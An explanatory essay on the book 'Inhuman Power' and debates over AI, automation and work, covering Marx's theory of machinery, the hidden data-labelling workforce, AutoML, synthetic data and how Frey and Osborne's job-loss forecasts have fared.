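# Nick Dyer-Witheford on AI, automation and the future of work in "Inhuman Power"

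## The book and the two views of automation it rejects

*Inhuman Power: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Capitalism* (2019), by Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff, is a Marxist book about artificial intelligence (AI), and much of it concerns work. Its labour argument is roughly that a divided and partly hidden workforce builds AI systems, which may then automate those workers' jobs and many others. The book argues that because the economy is capitalist, the people who lose out get insecure work or none, instead of the free time that labour-saving machinery seems likely to bring.

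Pluto Press published the book in June 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. All three authors were then at the University of Western Ontario's Faculty of Information and Media Studies. Dyer-Witheford, an associate professor, had been writing about computers and class since *Cyber-Marx* (1999). Kjøsen was an assistant professor who worked on logistics and retailing, and Steinhoff was finishing a doctorate on work in the AI industry. In DigiLabour's August 2019 interview, *Dyer-Witheford*, Dyer-Witheford calls his answers "a personal interpretation of a synthetic collaboration" and says that his co-authors might stress other things. He leans towards an economy that stops growing, for instance, while some of his co-authors are interested in a socialist transhumanism, the use of technology to remake human beings.

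The book has an introduction, three chapters and a conclusion. In chapter 1, "Means of Cognition", the authors describe the AI industry and argue that AI could become basic economic infrastructure. Chapter 2, "Automating the Social Factory", contains most of the argument about employment. "Social factory" is an Italian Marxist term for a society in which capital draws on households, schools and shops as well as factories. Chapter 3, "Perfect Machines, Inhuman Labour", is openly speculative and deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could apply what it learns from one kind of task to another. The conclusion, "Communist AI", is about what a different society might do with the technology.

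### The Marx behind the argument

The starting point is wage labour. Most people own no factory, land or stock of goods, so they sell their capacity to work to somebody who does. In *Capital Volume One*, Marx divides the working day into two parts. In the first, workers produce goods worth as much as their wage. In the second, they produce surplus value, which is the source of profit and for which the employer gives them no equivalent. If the first part takes five hours of a ten-hour day, and machinery then makes food and clothing cheaper so that four hours cover the wage, employers gain an hour although nobody works longer. John Stuart Mill had doubted whether machines had made anyone's work easier, and Marx replied that capitalists had never bought them for that purpose.

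Money spent on machines and materials is constant capital, and money spent on wages is variable capital. The names reflect what happens to value in production. A loom gradually passes its cost on to the cloth and adds nothing more, whereas workers can produce more value than they are paid. Harry Cleaver, in the study guide *Chapter 15*, finds it misleading to say that machines "transfer" value, since what counts is the labour that went into building them. The ratio of constant to variable capital, called the organic composition of capital, rises as machines replace workers.

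Marx gives the example of a carpet manufacturer who employs 100 people at £30 a year each, or £3,000 in wages, and spends another £3,000 on raw material. The ratio of constant capital (materials and machinery) to variable capital (wages) is one to one. The manufacturer then dismisses 50 workers and spends their £1,500 in wages on machinery. His investment is still £6,000, but £4,500 of it is now constant capital and £1,500 variable, a ratio of three to one, and the same money supports half as many jobs. Economists of the day argued that machinery frees enough capital to re-employ the people it displaces. In this example it frees none, because all the money saved on wages went into the machinery. If the machinery had cost only £1,000, the remaining £500 would have paid about 16 of the 50, and fewer once some of it had been spent on materials.

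Marx did not conclude that total employment must fall. He wrote that machinery may increase employment in other industries, but that new investment has to pay for those jobs and the dismissed carpet-makers may not get them. Some later Marxists, such as the theorist Caffentzis, go further. According to Non.copyriot's *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, a long blog summary of the book, Caffentzis holds that a rise in organic composition in one sector always brings a fall in another, as when service jobs multiplied after 1980.

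So machinery is a rival to workers. Between 1861 and 1868, British cotton mills added about 1.6 million spindles and their workforce fell by 50,505. Employers also use machinery as a weapon against workers, as other examples in Marx show. After long strikes by engineers in 1851, James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam-hammer, brought in self-acting tools that a boy could mind. He cut his workforce from 1,500 men to 750 and told a public commission that his profits had risen considerably. Andrew Ure, an enthusiast for the factory system, concluded that "the refractory hand of labour will always be taught docility". If Marx is right, the choice of a machine is never purely technical, because an employer may prefer the one that makes strikes harder.

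The book's title comes from Marx's *Third Manuscript* of 1844. There he described estrangement, the condition of people whose work, products and means of life belong to others, and concluded that "an inhuman power rules over everything". He added that this applies to capitalists too. This matters to the argument because it means that competition also drives the owners, and their greed is not the root of the trouble. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues present AI as the end point of the process, "the power of autonomous capital". They note that the inventor Ray Kurzweil dates the singularity, when computers are supposed to match human intelligence, to 2045, 201 years after Marx wrote the line.

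In chapter 3, the authors give up one of Marx's axioms, that only human labour creates value. They suggest that an AGI might create value too, in which case capitalism could carry on without people. Ramírez Chaves (2026), in *Poder inhumano*, a review of the Spanish translation, finds this part of the book least convincing. The reviewer objects that the authors treat labour as a set of mental abilities that animals or machines might share, whereas for Marx it was also a historical relation between people who own the means of production and people who do not. The authors raise the question of whether one AI would own the factories and another would have to work in them, but Ramírez Chaves still had that question after finishing the book. The nearer-term argument about jobs doesn't depend on the answer, since machines can displace workers whether or not they create value in Marx's sense.

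### Minimisers and maximisers

Dyer-Witheford expected liberals to be calm about AI. In his account, they see it as one more stage of market progress and think retraining and some privacy law will take care of the problems. He told DigiLabour that he was surprised by how calm the left was, and he found two separate reasons for it.

One group thinks AI is oversold. The book's main example is Astra Taylor, who wrote the essay "The Automation Charade" (2018). Khreiche (2020), in *Book Review*, places her beside Mary Gray, Siddharth Suri and Lilly Irani, who have all written about the people who clean data and watch over systems that pass for automatic. These "minimisers" argue that much automation is human work that customers cannot see, and that talk of robots helps keep wages down. Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors accept a fair amount of this, agreeing that "automation has an ideological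 function" and that employers use the threat of it to intimidate workers. Dyer-Witheford grants that the sceptical view "for the moment, undoubtedly contains a large part of truth", but he objects that it describes current technology and may not show where capitalist development is heading.

A year later, Aaron Benanav and Jason E. Smith made a stronger sceptical case in their books. As Horgan (2021) explains in *Android paranoia*, they argue that the economy is stagnating and that firms with weak profits and plenty of cheap labour have little reason to automate. Between 2015 and 2017, American corporations spent three of every five dollars of net profit on buying back their own shares. If machines were displacing workers on a large scale, productivity would have been climbing, and it was not. The reply to Taylor, that she underrates the technology, does not answer this argument, which would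 hold even if the technology worked perfectly.

The other group, the "maximisers", has high hopes of automation. Khreiche lists Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams's *Inventing the Future*, Paul Mason's *Postcapitalism* and Aaron Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism*. All three propose detaching modern technology from capitalism and putting it to other uses, and the best-known proposal combines automation with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. This current is usually called left accelerationism. Horgan reads it as often being as much a provocation to imagine life without drudgery as a forecast, which makes it harder to criticise than it looks. It has also lost support. Noys, who coined the term "accelerationism", remarks in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025) that few accelerationists seem to be left.

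Maximisers can with some justification quote Marx, who wrote that machinery considered alone shortens and lightens labour, but does the reverse in the service of capital. One might infer that the machines should be kept and put under different owners. Dyer-Witheford answers that this inference leaves out the darker side of Marx's thought, in which the machinery itself is a form of domination. The disagreement seems to have been friendly, since Srnicek praised the book on the publisher's page as "fascinating and pioneering".

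According to Ramírez Chaves, the book makes three charges against both camps: they overlook the threat that capitalist AI poses to workers and to human beings generally, they ignore the damage to nature, and they trust that speeding up AI will lead peacefully to socialism. The third charge can only apply to the maximisers, since Taylor thinks the machines are mostly for show and doesn't expect them to bring about socialism.

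The authors reject an assumption both camps share, that social change follows directly from technical development, rather than taking a position between them. Bozkurt (2023) points this out in a review also titled *Inhuman Power*. In their view, the outcome also depends on class conflict and competition between firms, and nobody can predict it. Khreiche quotes the key sentence from the book's introduction, which says that AI's future capacities and uses "can, and should, instil political vertigo".

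Dyer-Witheford and colleagues express the same doubt in their name for the present stage, "actually-existing AI-capitalism". The term echoes "actually-existing socialism", which people on the left once used for the Soviet bloc, and it denotes a period of experimental and uneven adoption. They allow that this period could drag on, collapse as the Soviet bloc did, or turn into a changed capitalism or some other kind of society. The figures they had were too inconsistent to help. One estimate put the AI industry's revenue at $126 billion in 2015, and another put worldwide spending on AI at $19.1 billion in 2018.

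Dyer-Witheford has kept this doubt in later work. In *Cybernetic Circulation Complex*, Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni (2026) consider the possibility that generative AI, which produces text and images, will fail and that the boom will prove to be a bubble. They had in mind chatbots that invent answers and the sell-off of technology shares in August 2024.

The publisher's blurb says that AI on its current path "will render humanity obsolete" or turn it into a species of transhuman wage workers, but the authors are much less certain. A weakness of their claim that the future is open is that no single event could refute it. Evidence can, however, bear on the short- and middle-term predictions Dyer-Witheford makes in the interview. He expects harder exploitation of people at work in the short term, attacks on jobs in fields such as transport and call centres in the middle term, and a successor species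 only in the long term.

### AI as infrastructure

The book's own proposal starts from Andrew Ng's 2016 slogan that AI is "the new electricity". Ng had led AI research at Google and Baidu. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues take the idea seriously and restate it in Marx's terms. Marx called the technologies, institutions and practices that every business in a given time and place relies on the "general conditions of production". These included "means of communication and transport" such as roads, railways and telegraphs. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues add "means of cognition", by which they mean machine perception and reasoning that any firm could take for granted.

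A general condition of production reaches further than ordinary automation. A manufacturer who buys a robot replaces some workers in one plant, whereas electricity changed what every plant could do and how owners laid it out. If AI goes the same way, a small firm could rent the ability to read documents or answer customers from a supplier such as Google or Amazon, much as it pays for power. Dyer-Witheford points out that a general condition of production is not necessarily free, since the railway magnates made their millions from one.

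The authors think two features of the industry make this plausible. States subsidise AI heavily for economic and military reasons, and the big companies give away many of their programming tools, which draws outside developers on to their platforms. Khreiche's example is Microsoft's purchase of GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Microsoft had once fiercely defended software licences.

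"Inhuman Power" says the companies want a level of automation "giving capital unprecedented independence from labour", which it presents as an aim and a possibility. In 2019 the authors judged that any such transformation was still in its earliest phases. They cited a survey of attendees at an applied AI conference, which found that adoption was low and that the largest technology firms had most of the successes.

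### The break with post-operaismo

One school of Marxists thought capital could not become independent of labour. Operaismo, or "workerism", took shape in Italy in the 1960s and is the source of what English speakers call autonomist Marxism. Its writers argued that when workers organised, employers brought in new machinery and reorganised production to break them up. They rejected the idea that technology simply progresses. The writers of its later form, post-operaismo, were far more optimistic. They thought computers and networks had spread knowledge and cooperation among a "multitude" of workers who could turn the same tools to their own ends.

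Dyer-Witheford had helped to spread that optimism, and he told DigiLabour that "a certain amount of auto-critique is in order". The history of the internet after the 1990s changed his mind. Google, Amazon and Facebook consolidated their hold on it and gathered the data that made possible the breakthroughs in machine learning, which is software that finds patterns in examples instead of following rules written by hand. He says that people who hope AI will free humans from capital should consider the reverse, that "capital becomes free from the human".

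The theoretical dispute is about the "general intellect", a phrase from Marx's notebooks. Post-operaismo writers locate it in the abilities of a networked population. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues return to what they regard as Marx's original sense, knowledge that capital has built into machines and "excised from social human labour". For the same reason, they insist that "means of cognition" has nothing to do with the economist Yann Moulier-Boutang's "cognitive capitalism", in which human beings still do the thinking that matters.

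*Inhuman Power* keeps more of the older tradition than the quarrel suggests. Chapter 2 relies on the idea of class composition, or how the organisation of work shapes what workers can do together politically. Ramírez Chaves reads the book as treating AI partly as capital's response to workers' attempts to regroup after the 2008 financial crisis, which follows operaismo's method but reaches a gloomier conclusion. The publisher describes AI as a new kind of machine that Marx could not have anticipated, but others in the field would place the historical break elsewhere. Pasquinelli (2026), in *Vectors for Workers*, dates the automation of knowledge back to at least the industrial revolution.

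The two sides disagree less about the present, though, than about the future. Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors concede that AI development still depends largely on data from that same networked multitude, and on people to process it, some of whom label images for a few cents each.

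## The hidden workers behind machine learning

Those labellers are at the bottom of a workforce whose best-paid members earn more in a day than many labellers earn in several months. According to Non.copyriot's summary, the book divides the making of a machine-learning system into three stages: preparing data, building a model from it, and monitoring the model once it is in use. Building the model gets most of the attention but takes little of the time. *Critiquing the New Autonomy of Immaterial Labour* (2019), the thesis Steinhoff completed a few months after the book came out, cites a 2016 survey by CrowdFlower, which sold data-labelling services and so had an interest in the result. The survey found that data scientists spent 60 per cent of their working time cleaning and organising data, 19 per cent collecting it, and 7 per cent building training sets and refining algorithms.

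### Who does what, and for how much

At the first stage, programmers choose the records they need, put them in one format and remove errors. Most commercial systems in 2019 used supervised learning, in which software learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answer. Companies buy much of this data labelling as clickwork, small online tasks paid by the piece. The best-known marketplace is Amazon Mechanical Turk, named after an eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside. Other companies send the work to contractors in countries such as Indonesia, India and Venezuela. Between 2007 and 2010, 49,000 people on Mechanical Turk labelled the 14 million pictures in ImageNet, which many image-recognition systems learned from. Steinhoff reports that such workers often average less than $5 an hour, while Jones (2021), in *The Mechanical Turk*, gives a figure below $2.

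Specialists run the second stage. They choose a learning method, design the network's layout, train it and compare the results. They rely a good deal on guesswork, and one engineer told Steinhoff that there is "a lot of dark art" in it. *Inhuman Power* quotes a 2017 *New York Times* report that typical AI specialists, some fresh from a doctorate, could get $300,000 to $500,000 a year in pay and company stock. Over a 2,000-hour year, even the lower figure is $150 an hour, at least thirty times what the labellers made. The newspaper's evidence was thin, since it came from nine people who worked for big technology companies or had considered offers from them. But the accounts of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, also suggest high pay, with staff costs averaging $345,000 per employee in 2016. Salaries were lower outside the big technology companies. In a large 2018 survey that Steinhoff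 cites, the median for American data scientists and machine-learning specialists was $102,000.

Both groups do monitoring. Engineers watch charts of the model's performance and retrain it on fresh data, sometimes daily. Lower-paid workers check what it produces. Non.copyriot mentions 10,000 raters whom Google hired to watch YouTube videos. *The More AI Progresses, the Greater the Need for Human Labor* (Casilli, 2024) describes people who compare a voice assistant's transcript with the recording. Content moderators have the worst job, because some classify thousands of violent or pornographic images a day.

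In *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) add a kind of work that doesn't fit neatly into the three stages, in which people do the job that customers think the software is doing. When Google launched Duplex, an assistant that telephoned restaurants to book tables, humans made or helped with about 40 per cent of the calls, according to Casilli. Expensify, which advertised automatic processing of receipts, was sending some receipts, including home addresses, to Mechanical Turk workers.

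Casilli's research team has interviewed and surveyed these workers in several countries. Many are overqualified, including one in Madagascar with a doctorate. Some workers there earned €90 to €100 a month, slightly under the national average and too little to live on in the capital. In Venezuela, where an average income was five to eight dollars a day, workers could double it with tasks that paid a few cents each. In France, the work was usually a second income. One worker there helped develop a Microsoft voice assistant through a Chinese platform, a Japanese recruiter and a Spanish subcontractor, which makes it hard to say who the employer was.

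### From driving video to a trained model

Carmakers are among the largest buyers of this labour, according to *Micro-work, artificial intelligence and the automotive industry*, so driving video makes a good example. The numbers here are illustrative. A company wants software that can recognise vehicles, pedestrians and stop signs. It sends out a car with a human driver and a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, or 108,000 an hour. Most of the pictures are nearly identical, so an engineer keeps one per second, which leaves 3,600 an hour.

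The company posts these pictures on a labelling site. Workers draw an outline around each object and choose its name from a list. If a picture contains ten objects and each takes ten seconds, one hour of driving needs 100 hours of labelling. A thousand hours of driving would keep 50 people labelling full-time for a year.

An engineer sets aside some of the labelled pictures for testing and gives the rest to a neural network, a program with very many adjustable values. Its first guesses are random. The training software compares them with the workers' labels, changes the values slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. If all goes well, the network can then find a stop sign in new pictures, including signs in rain or at an odd angle. The engineer checks this with the test pictures, and the company installs the network in its cars. When a car misreads a sign half covered by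 snow, the company sends the footage back to the labellers.

Labellers may not know what their work is for. Jones quotes a study of people who worked on pictures for self-driving cars, some of whom had to mark roads and say whether the surface was sand or pebbles. Some thought the pictures were for a video game, and others guessed they were for a census of racetracks. *Crowdworking as Intensified Real Subsumption* (Akdoğan, 2024) uses this workforce as evidence against the hopeful Italian Marxists whom Dyer-Witheford once followed, since labellers paid by the piece have very little control over what they do.

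A network trained on the workers' labels can make the first attempt at labelling the next hour of video, so that workers only correct its mistakes. Steinhoff found companies developing such "automatic annotation" in 2019. If correcting takes a fifth as long as labelling from scratch, the hour of video needs 20 hours of human work instead of 100. Employment could still rise, but only if the company wanted more than five times as much video labelled.

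### Working themselves out of a job

The book's most distinctive claim about this workforce is that data scientists and the people who clean their data may both be "working themselves out of a job" (p. 79, quoted by Khreiche). A mechanic who built looms in 1800 put weavers out of work while his own trade was safe, but it became less safe when, as Marx described, industry started to make machines with machines. Steinhoff makes that comparison in DigiLabour's *Marxism and Work in the AI Industry*, an interview from October 2021. The book's claim is cautious, since it says only that this "may" happen and gives no date. Non.copyriot's summary is even more cautious and leaves it unclear whether AI will replace software engineers.

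The book's argument is compatible with what the minimisers found. In a passage that Jones quotes, Lilly Irani explains that companies hide the human work behind their software because investors offer better terms to a start-up they regard as a technology company than to one they regard as a supplier of labour. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri call such jobs "ghost work". "Inhuman Power" objects only that such work does not prove automation a sham. The driving example supports this, because the labels allowed the company to cut the hours.

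Gray and Suri's answer is what they call the paradox of automation's last mile. Once workers have trained a system to do one task, engineers give them the next task that it can't do, so "the desire to eliminate human labor always generates new tasks for humans". Steinhoff replies that new tasks may not keep appearing, because the "always" rests on past cases. But in 2019 he had little to offer as an alternative. He conceded that attempts to automate ghost work had not fully succeeded, and none of the 15 people in his interview study did that work, because he hadn't realised how important it was when he chose them. He did cite one expert's 2018 forecast that labelling would be fully automatic in five to ten years, or between 2023 and 2028.

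### More labellers or fewer

Casilli thinks the forecast is wrong in principle because AI systems "cannot train and test themselves". He expects demand for microwork (his word for clickwork) to grow as people use AI more. ChatGPT seemed to support his view. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and by January 2023 it was publicly known that workers in Kenya, recruited through a firm called Sama, were helping to train and moderate it. Casilli adds that OpenAI's internal documents mention others in South Africa, the Philippines, India, Turkey and the United States. Schmidt, in *Crowdsourced Production of AI Training Data*, had also interviewed experts on the car industry and found no sign that the need for labelling would end.

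This is good evidence that demand was growing, but not that machines can never take over the training. In the driving example, labour per hour of video can fall while total labour rises, and as long as that continues, Casilli and the book can both be right. They disagree about whether the volume of work will always grow enough to outweigh the savings. Casilli's reason looks weak here. Most of the text that a chatbot learns from needs no labeller, since the next word on the page serves as the right answer. Labellers later correct and rank what the chatbot writes. And in 2013 DeepMind had a program that learned to play Atari games by trial and error, using only the screen and a signal of how well it was doing.

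Jones explains the growth in clickwork differently. He estimates that about 20 million people did it in 2021, though he says no precise figure exists, and he thinks many do it because they could find nothing else. He argues that call-centre workers threatened by chatbots and checkout staff threatened by automated shops are the most likely to end up in "the grim sanctuary of online tasks". In a survey by the International Labour Organization, 36 per cent of clickworkers regularly worked seven days a week. If Jones is right, large numbers of people on a labelling site could be a sign that automation is eliminating jobs elsewhere, so the number of workers alone can't settle the disagreement between Casilli and the book.

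Jones's explanation fits the graduates Casilli studied in Madagascar, who had few other job options. It fits less well in France, where most workers were supplementing another income. His claim that chatbots push people onto labelling sites is plausible but not backed by measurements. Weak economies can also push people onto these sites without AI replacing their jobs, and Jones himself blames slow growth as well.

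Jones agrees with *Inhuman Power* that clickworkers may be training their replacements. He adds that Mechanical Turk's terms allow Amazon to keep the finished work and use it to improve its own machine-learning products, which makes it more likely that the workers are doing so. He infers that Amazon also gets a record of how each task was done, and that this record is worth more to Amazon than its commission.

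### Training without the workers

Steinhoff has since studied ways for companies to do without such workers. One is synthetic data, which companies generate with software instead of collecting from the world. A simulator that draws a street records where it puts the stop sign, so nobody has to outline and label the sign by hand. *Toward a political economy of synthetic data* (Steinhoff, 2022) begins with a different motive for using it, which is that companies get much of their data by watching people, and the public and regulators increasingly object. Steinhoff told DigiLabour that machine learning's reliance on data from human activity might be a weak point for capital, but that he was more interested in how capital was trying to avoid that reliance.

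Companies were soon using the method widely. *Machine learning and the politics of synthetic data* (Jacobsen, 2023) lists facial recognition, self-driving cars and weapons detection among its uses. Generative models, including large language models, now produce most synthetic data, according to *Machine learning, synthetic data and the politics of difference* (Jacobsen, 2025). One AI system therefore supplies the training material for another, which is close to what Casilli said could not happen. Jacobsen warns that models trained this way may look more representative and still miss much of how people actually live. People still have to check for omissions, such as snow missing from a simulated street, but this testing may take far fewer people than labelling every picture.

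The specialists face a version of the same thing in automated machine learning, or AutoML. A network with ten layers can have about ten billion possible designs. A human expert tries a few on instinct, while AutoML software tests thousands and keeps the best. In April 2019 Google entered an AutoML system in a one-off contest to predict faults in car parts, and it came second against some of the strongest competitors in data science.

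Steinhoff told DigiLabour that in data science "the workers are automating their own work". He finds it interesting that AutoML did not need a written description of that work. Managers used to study a worker and write down each step before building a machine to perform it. Nobody could write down the "dark art" of designing networks, but AutoML got around this by brute force. If he is right, a skill that is hard to explain protects workers less than people tend to assume.

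Employers can make a job cheaper before software takes it over completely. Steinhoff says companies already pass the routine parts of data science to lower-paid analysts. Chaudhuri and Chandhiramowuli followed a team of data workers at an Indian AI start-up. As the company turned more of their work into fixed rules, it valued the work less and the young employees lost skills. Both studies describe people who keep their jobs on worse terms, which the phrase "out of a job" doesn't cover.

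### What the specialists expected

In interviews in 2017 and early 2018, Steinhoff asked people in the industry whether AI would take over their own work, and they disagreed sharply. A programmer thought that 70 to 80 per cent of programming was drudgery that would be automated, and he was applying for a doctorate in mathematics as a way out. One chief executive expected that within 20 years people would describe the app they wanted and a computer would build it. Another dismissed the idea because, he said, none of the many attempts at software that writes software was in use at real companies.

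That last view was soon out of date. In his 2019 thesis, Steinhoff reported that AI was increasingly being used to automate AI work. Some specialists encouraged this. One data scientist told him that he asked everyone in his team to look for routine work and automate it where they could, and a machine-learning scientist called such automation a convenience that left more time for important things.

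This supports half of the sentence on page 79. People who build AI were willingly automating some of their own tasks. They are also expensive, creative workers, whose work one might have expected to be automated last.

Automating tasks does not necessarily cut jobs, however. Suppose AI raised the amount of code per engineer fiftyfold, and engineers personally wrote only 3 per cent of it. They would still be writing one and a half times as much as before. A fast-growing AI company can automate most of its programming and keep hiring programmers, for the same reason that the carmaker in the example might need more labellers. Whether it does depends on how much more software it wants and how long people still need to check the machine's work.

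Even a count of layoffs would miss much of the work that labellers lose. An engineer has a salary and a contract, so a company that no longer needs him has to dismiss him. When tasks run out on a clickwork site, the site dismisses nobody, and people log in, find less to do, and earn less that week.

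## Forecasts of job loss and how they have fared

The best-known forecast of job loss is Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), which estimated that 47 per cent of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation. Carl Benedikt Frey studies work and technology and Michael Osborne is a machine-learning researcher, both at Oxford. They asked which existing jobs computers could do, and did not try to estimate how many people would actually lose their jobs.

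### Where the 47 per cent comes from

They began with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations and rates the abilities each one requires. After merging some entries and dropping those with missing data, they had 702 occupations, which covered about 97 per cent of American jobs in 2010.

With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 of these occupations by hand, choosing only ones they felt sure about. An occupation got a 1 if computers could take it over, meaning that state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. Cashiers, taxi drivers and paralegals got a 1, while nurses, lawyers and chief executives got a 0.

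To extend their analysis from 70 occupations to 702, Frey and Osborne needed characteristics that O*NET had rated for all of them. They chose nine that represented things computers were bad at in 2013. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces represented physical difficulty. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts represented creativity. The other four were social: perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

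A statistical classifier then learned how the nine ratings were related to the labels. It gives every occupation a score, *f*, which is similar for occupations with similar ratings, and converts it into a probability with the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)). A score of 0 gives 50 per cent and a score of 2 gives 88 per cent. An occupation that resembles none of the 70 gets a score near 0, so a probability of about 50 per cent may only mean that the classifier had little relevant data.

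Frey and Osborne classed occupations with a probability of automation above 70 per cent as high risk and those below 30 per cent as low risk. They found that 47 per cent of workers were in high-risk occupations, 19 per cent in medium-risk ones and 33 per cent in low-risk ones (the figures are rounded). They described the high-risk occupations as potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation, public resistance and any new jobs that might appear, all of which affect unemployment.

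To check the classifier, the researchers trained it on half of the 70 labels and had it predict the other half, repeating this with 100 random splits. Given one occupation they had labelled automatable and one they had labelled not automatable, it ranked the first as more automatable about 89 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that they labelled consistently, but not that they were right about the technology.

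The classifier also overruled some of the labels. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* points to surveyors and judicial law clerks, whom the researchers had labelled automatable but the classifier gave only a 38 and 41 per cent chance of automation. The researchers had labelled waiters not automatable, but the classifier gave them 94 per cent, so all American waiters are counted in the 47 per cent. Frey and Osborne wanted the classifier to correct mistaken labels. But they had picked these occupations because they were confident about them, and it is hard to see why a classifier using nine ratings would be more accurate than their own labels.

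### Tasks instead of occupations

The main correction came from the economists Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016). In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, they objected that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations, and that people with the same job title often do quite different tasks. They drew on an international survey in which workers report what they do at work. They used the American answers to estimate how Frey and Osborne's scores varied with workers' tasks and with characteristics such as education and pay, then predicted a separate score for each worker. Only 9 per cent of American workers had a score of 70 per cent or more. The average share for 21 OECD countries was also 9 per cent, ranging from 6 per cent in South Korea and Estonia to 12 per cent in Germany and Austria. An earlier study that applied the American occupation scores directly to Germany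 had put the share there at 59 per cent.

Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a score of 98 per cent, and so counted all of them as high risk. But according to Arntz and colleagues, only 24 per cent of these clerks do their job with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Frey and Osborne's method works from a description of the occupation, so it would give the same score to a clerk who enters invoices alone all day and one who spends half the week asking managers about missing receipts and explaining the accounts to the owner. Arntz and colleagues' method would give the second clerk a lower score. The contrast is greater for shop assistants, whom Frey and Osborne scored at 92 per cent, although only 4 per cent of them work with neither group work nor face-to-face contact.

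Arntz and colleagues kept the Oxford researchers' judgements of what machines can do and changed only how they applied them to workers, so the 9 per cent is not an independent estimate. Some of the fall is probably statistical, because predictions of this kind tend to bunch towards the middle, which leaves fewer people above the fixed 70 per cent threshold. Arntz and colleagues thought even their own figure might overstate job losses, because firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks and new technology creates jobs.

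Frey and Osborne eventually answered this kind of criticism with the example of lamplighters. Electric street lights replaced them without anyone building a robot that could carry a ladder and climb a lamp-post. *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, a reappraisal the pair finished in 2023, argues that anyone who counts the tasks a machine can do will wrongly conclude that such jobs are safe. The sociable bookkeeper may be in the same position. If the bank sends every receipt straight to the accounting software, nobody has to be chased for receipts. This is a good reply, but it doesn't support the 47 per cent estimate, because if employers can redesign the work, ratings of how people do a job now are a poor guide to its future, whether they describe an occupation or a single worker.

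In a later report, the OECD estimated that 14 per cent of jobs were highly automatable and that another 32 per cent could change substantially. Robotics and Automation News ran the story under the headline *OECD says automation will end 14 per cent of jobs*. Many people had also read the earlier 47 per cent figure as a forecast of job losses.

### Apocalyptics and business as usual

Dyer-Witheford sorts the public debate into two camps. The "AI apocalyptics", mostly computer scientists, expect sudden job losses across many kinds of work and a general crisis of employment. The "business as usual" theorists, mostly mainstream economists, reply that technology has always destroyed jobs in some industries and created them in others. According to Non.copyriot's summary of the book, the apocalyptics stress that computing improves at an accelerating rate and that AI can spread through every industry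 at once, which would leave displaced workers with no obvious industry to move to.

Arntz and colleagues are close to the business-as-usual position. They concluded that automation was unlikely to destroy large numbers of jobs, though they expected low-skilled workers to bear most of the burden of adjusting. Frey and Osborne are harder to place, because their estimate became the apocalyptics' favourite statistic even though they had declined to forecast employment.

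Dyer-Witheford told DigiLabour that the whole argument had become "very choreographed and predictable, though also highly speculative". He and his co-authors don't trust the market to replace lost jobs on its own, a point Bozkurt also finds in chapter 2. They think it quite possible that AI will enlarge what Marx called the surplus population, the people capital needs as workers only now and then or not at all, and that it may eventually cause a general crisis of employment. They disagree with the apocalyptics about how fast this will happen. Dyer-Witheford thinks the crisis may come as a "slow tsunami", mixed up with capitalism's ordinary booms and slumps.

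He doesn't spell out the mechanism in the interview, but it could work like this. During a boom, a company can automate some of its office work and still hire, because orders are rising. In a slump it lays people off, and in the recovery it buys software instead of rehiring them. No one sees a wave of robots replacing people, because each round of layoffs looks like part of an ordinary recession.

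This is more plausible than a sudden collapse, but much harder to test. A weak job market could be the early part of the tsunami, or just the result of the slow growth that Benanav blames in *Automation and the Future of Work*. A fair test would examine whether employment recovers less after each slump in the occupations most exposed to AI than in others. That would take at least one full business cycle, and probably more.

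Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors have another reason not to forecast. They believe class conflict helps to decide the outcome, so the number of jobs lost depends partly on how workers respond. Frey has come to a rather similar view from outside Marxism. An LSE Blogs review of his 2019 book *The Technology Trap* quotes his premise that whether workers lose their jobs to robots depends on "the societal distribution of political power".

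There is some evidence for this. Frey and Osborne mention the 2023 joint strike by Hollywood screenwriters and actors, which shut down film and television production and was partly about generative AI. They also mention taxi drivers' protests, which held back Uber in Germany. They expected office workers to resist AI more effectively than factory workers had resisted robots, because office workers have more political influence. O*NET does not rate occupations on their workers' ability to strike.

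### What Frey and Osborne got wrong

The first decade of the "decade or two" in Frey and Osborne's 2013 paper ended in 2023. Far fewer than 47 per cent of American jobs had disappeared by then, but Frey and Osborne had never said that 47 per cent would. It is fairer to judge their paper by whether it listed the right occupations.

In 2013, Frey and Osborne put the risk of automation at 4 per cent for writers, 8 per cent for graphic designers and 11 per cent for reporters, because they expected computers to struggle with creative and social work. Chatbots and image generators then learned to do a fair amount of both. In their reappraisal, Frey and Osborne conceded that the scope for automation had widened, and suggested that if people can do a task remotely, a computer may be able to do it too. They had put the risk for travel agents at 10 per cent in 2013, but now expected the occupation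 to vanish.

Frey and Osborne wrote in their 2013 paper that the work of software engineers might soon be largely open to automation, yet the table at the back gives application developers only a 4 per cent probability of automation. The classifier relied on the nine ratings, not on the paper's discussion of programs that write programs, and it put developers among the safe occupations because their work needs a good deal of originality.

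The forecasters had also predicted that automation would mainly hit low-paid workers with little education. Generative AI made that doubtful, since it is best at desk work.

Even so, Frey and Osborne did not expect generative AI to cause widespread job losses. They compared its effect to Uber's. Once drivers had satellite navigation, knowing the streets of New York was less valuable, and people without that knowledge could drive for a living. The number of jobs did not fall, but established drivers earned less. Frey and Osborne thought that chatbots would similarly help average writers and designers compete with better ones.

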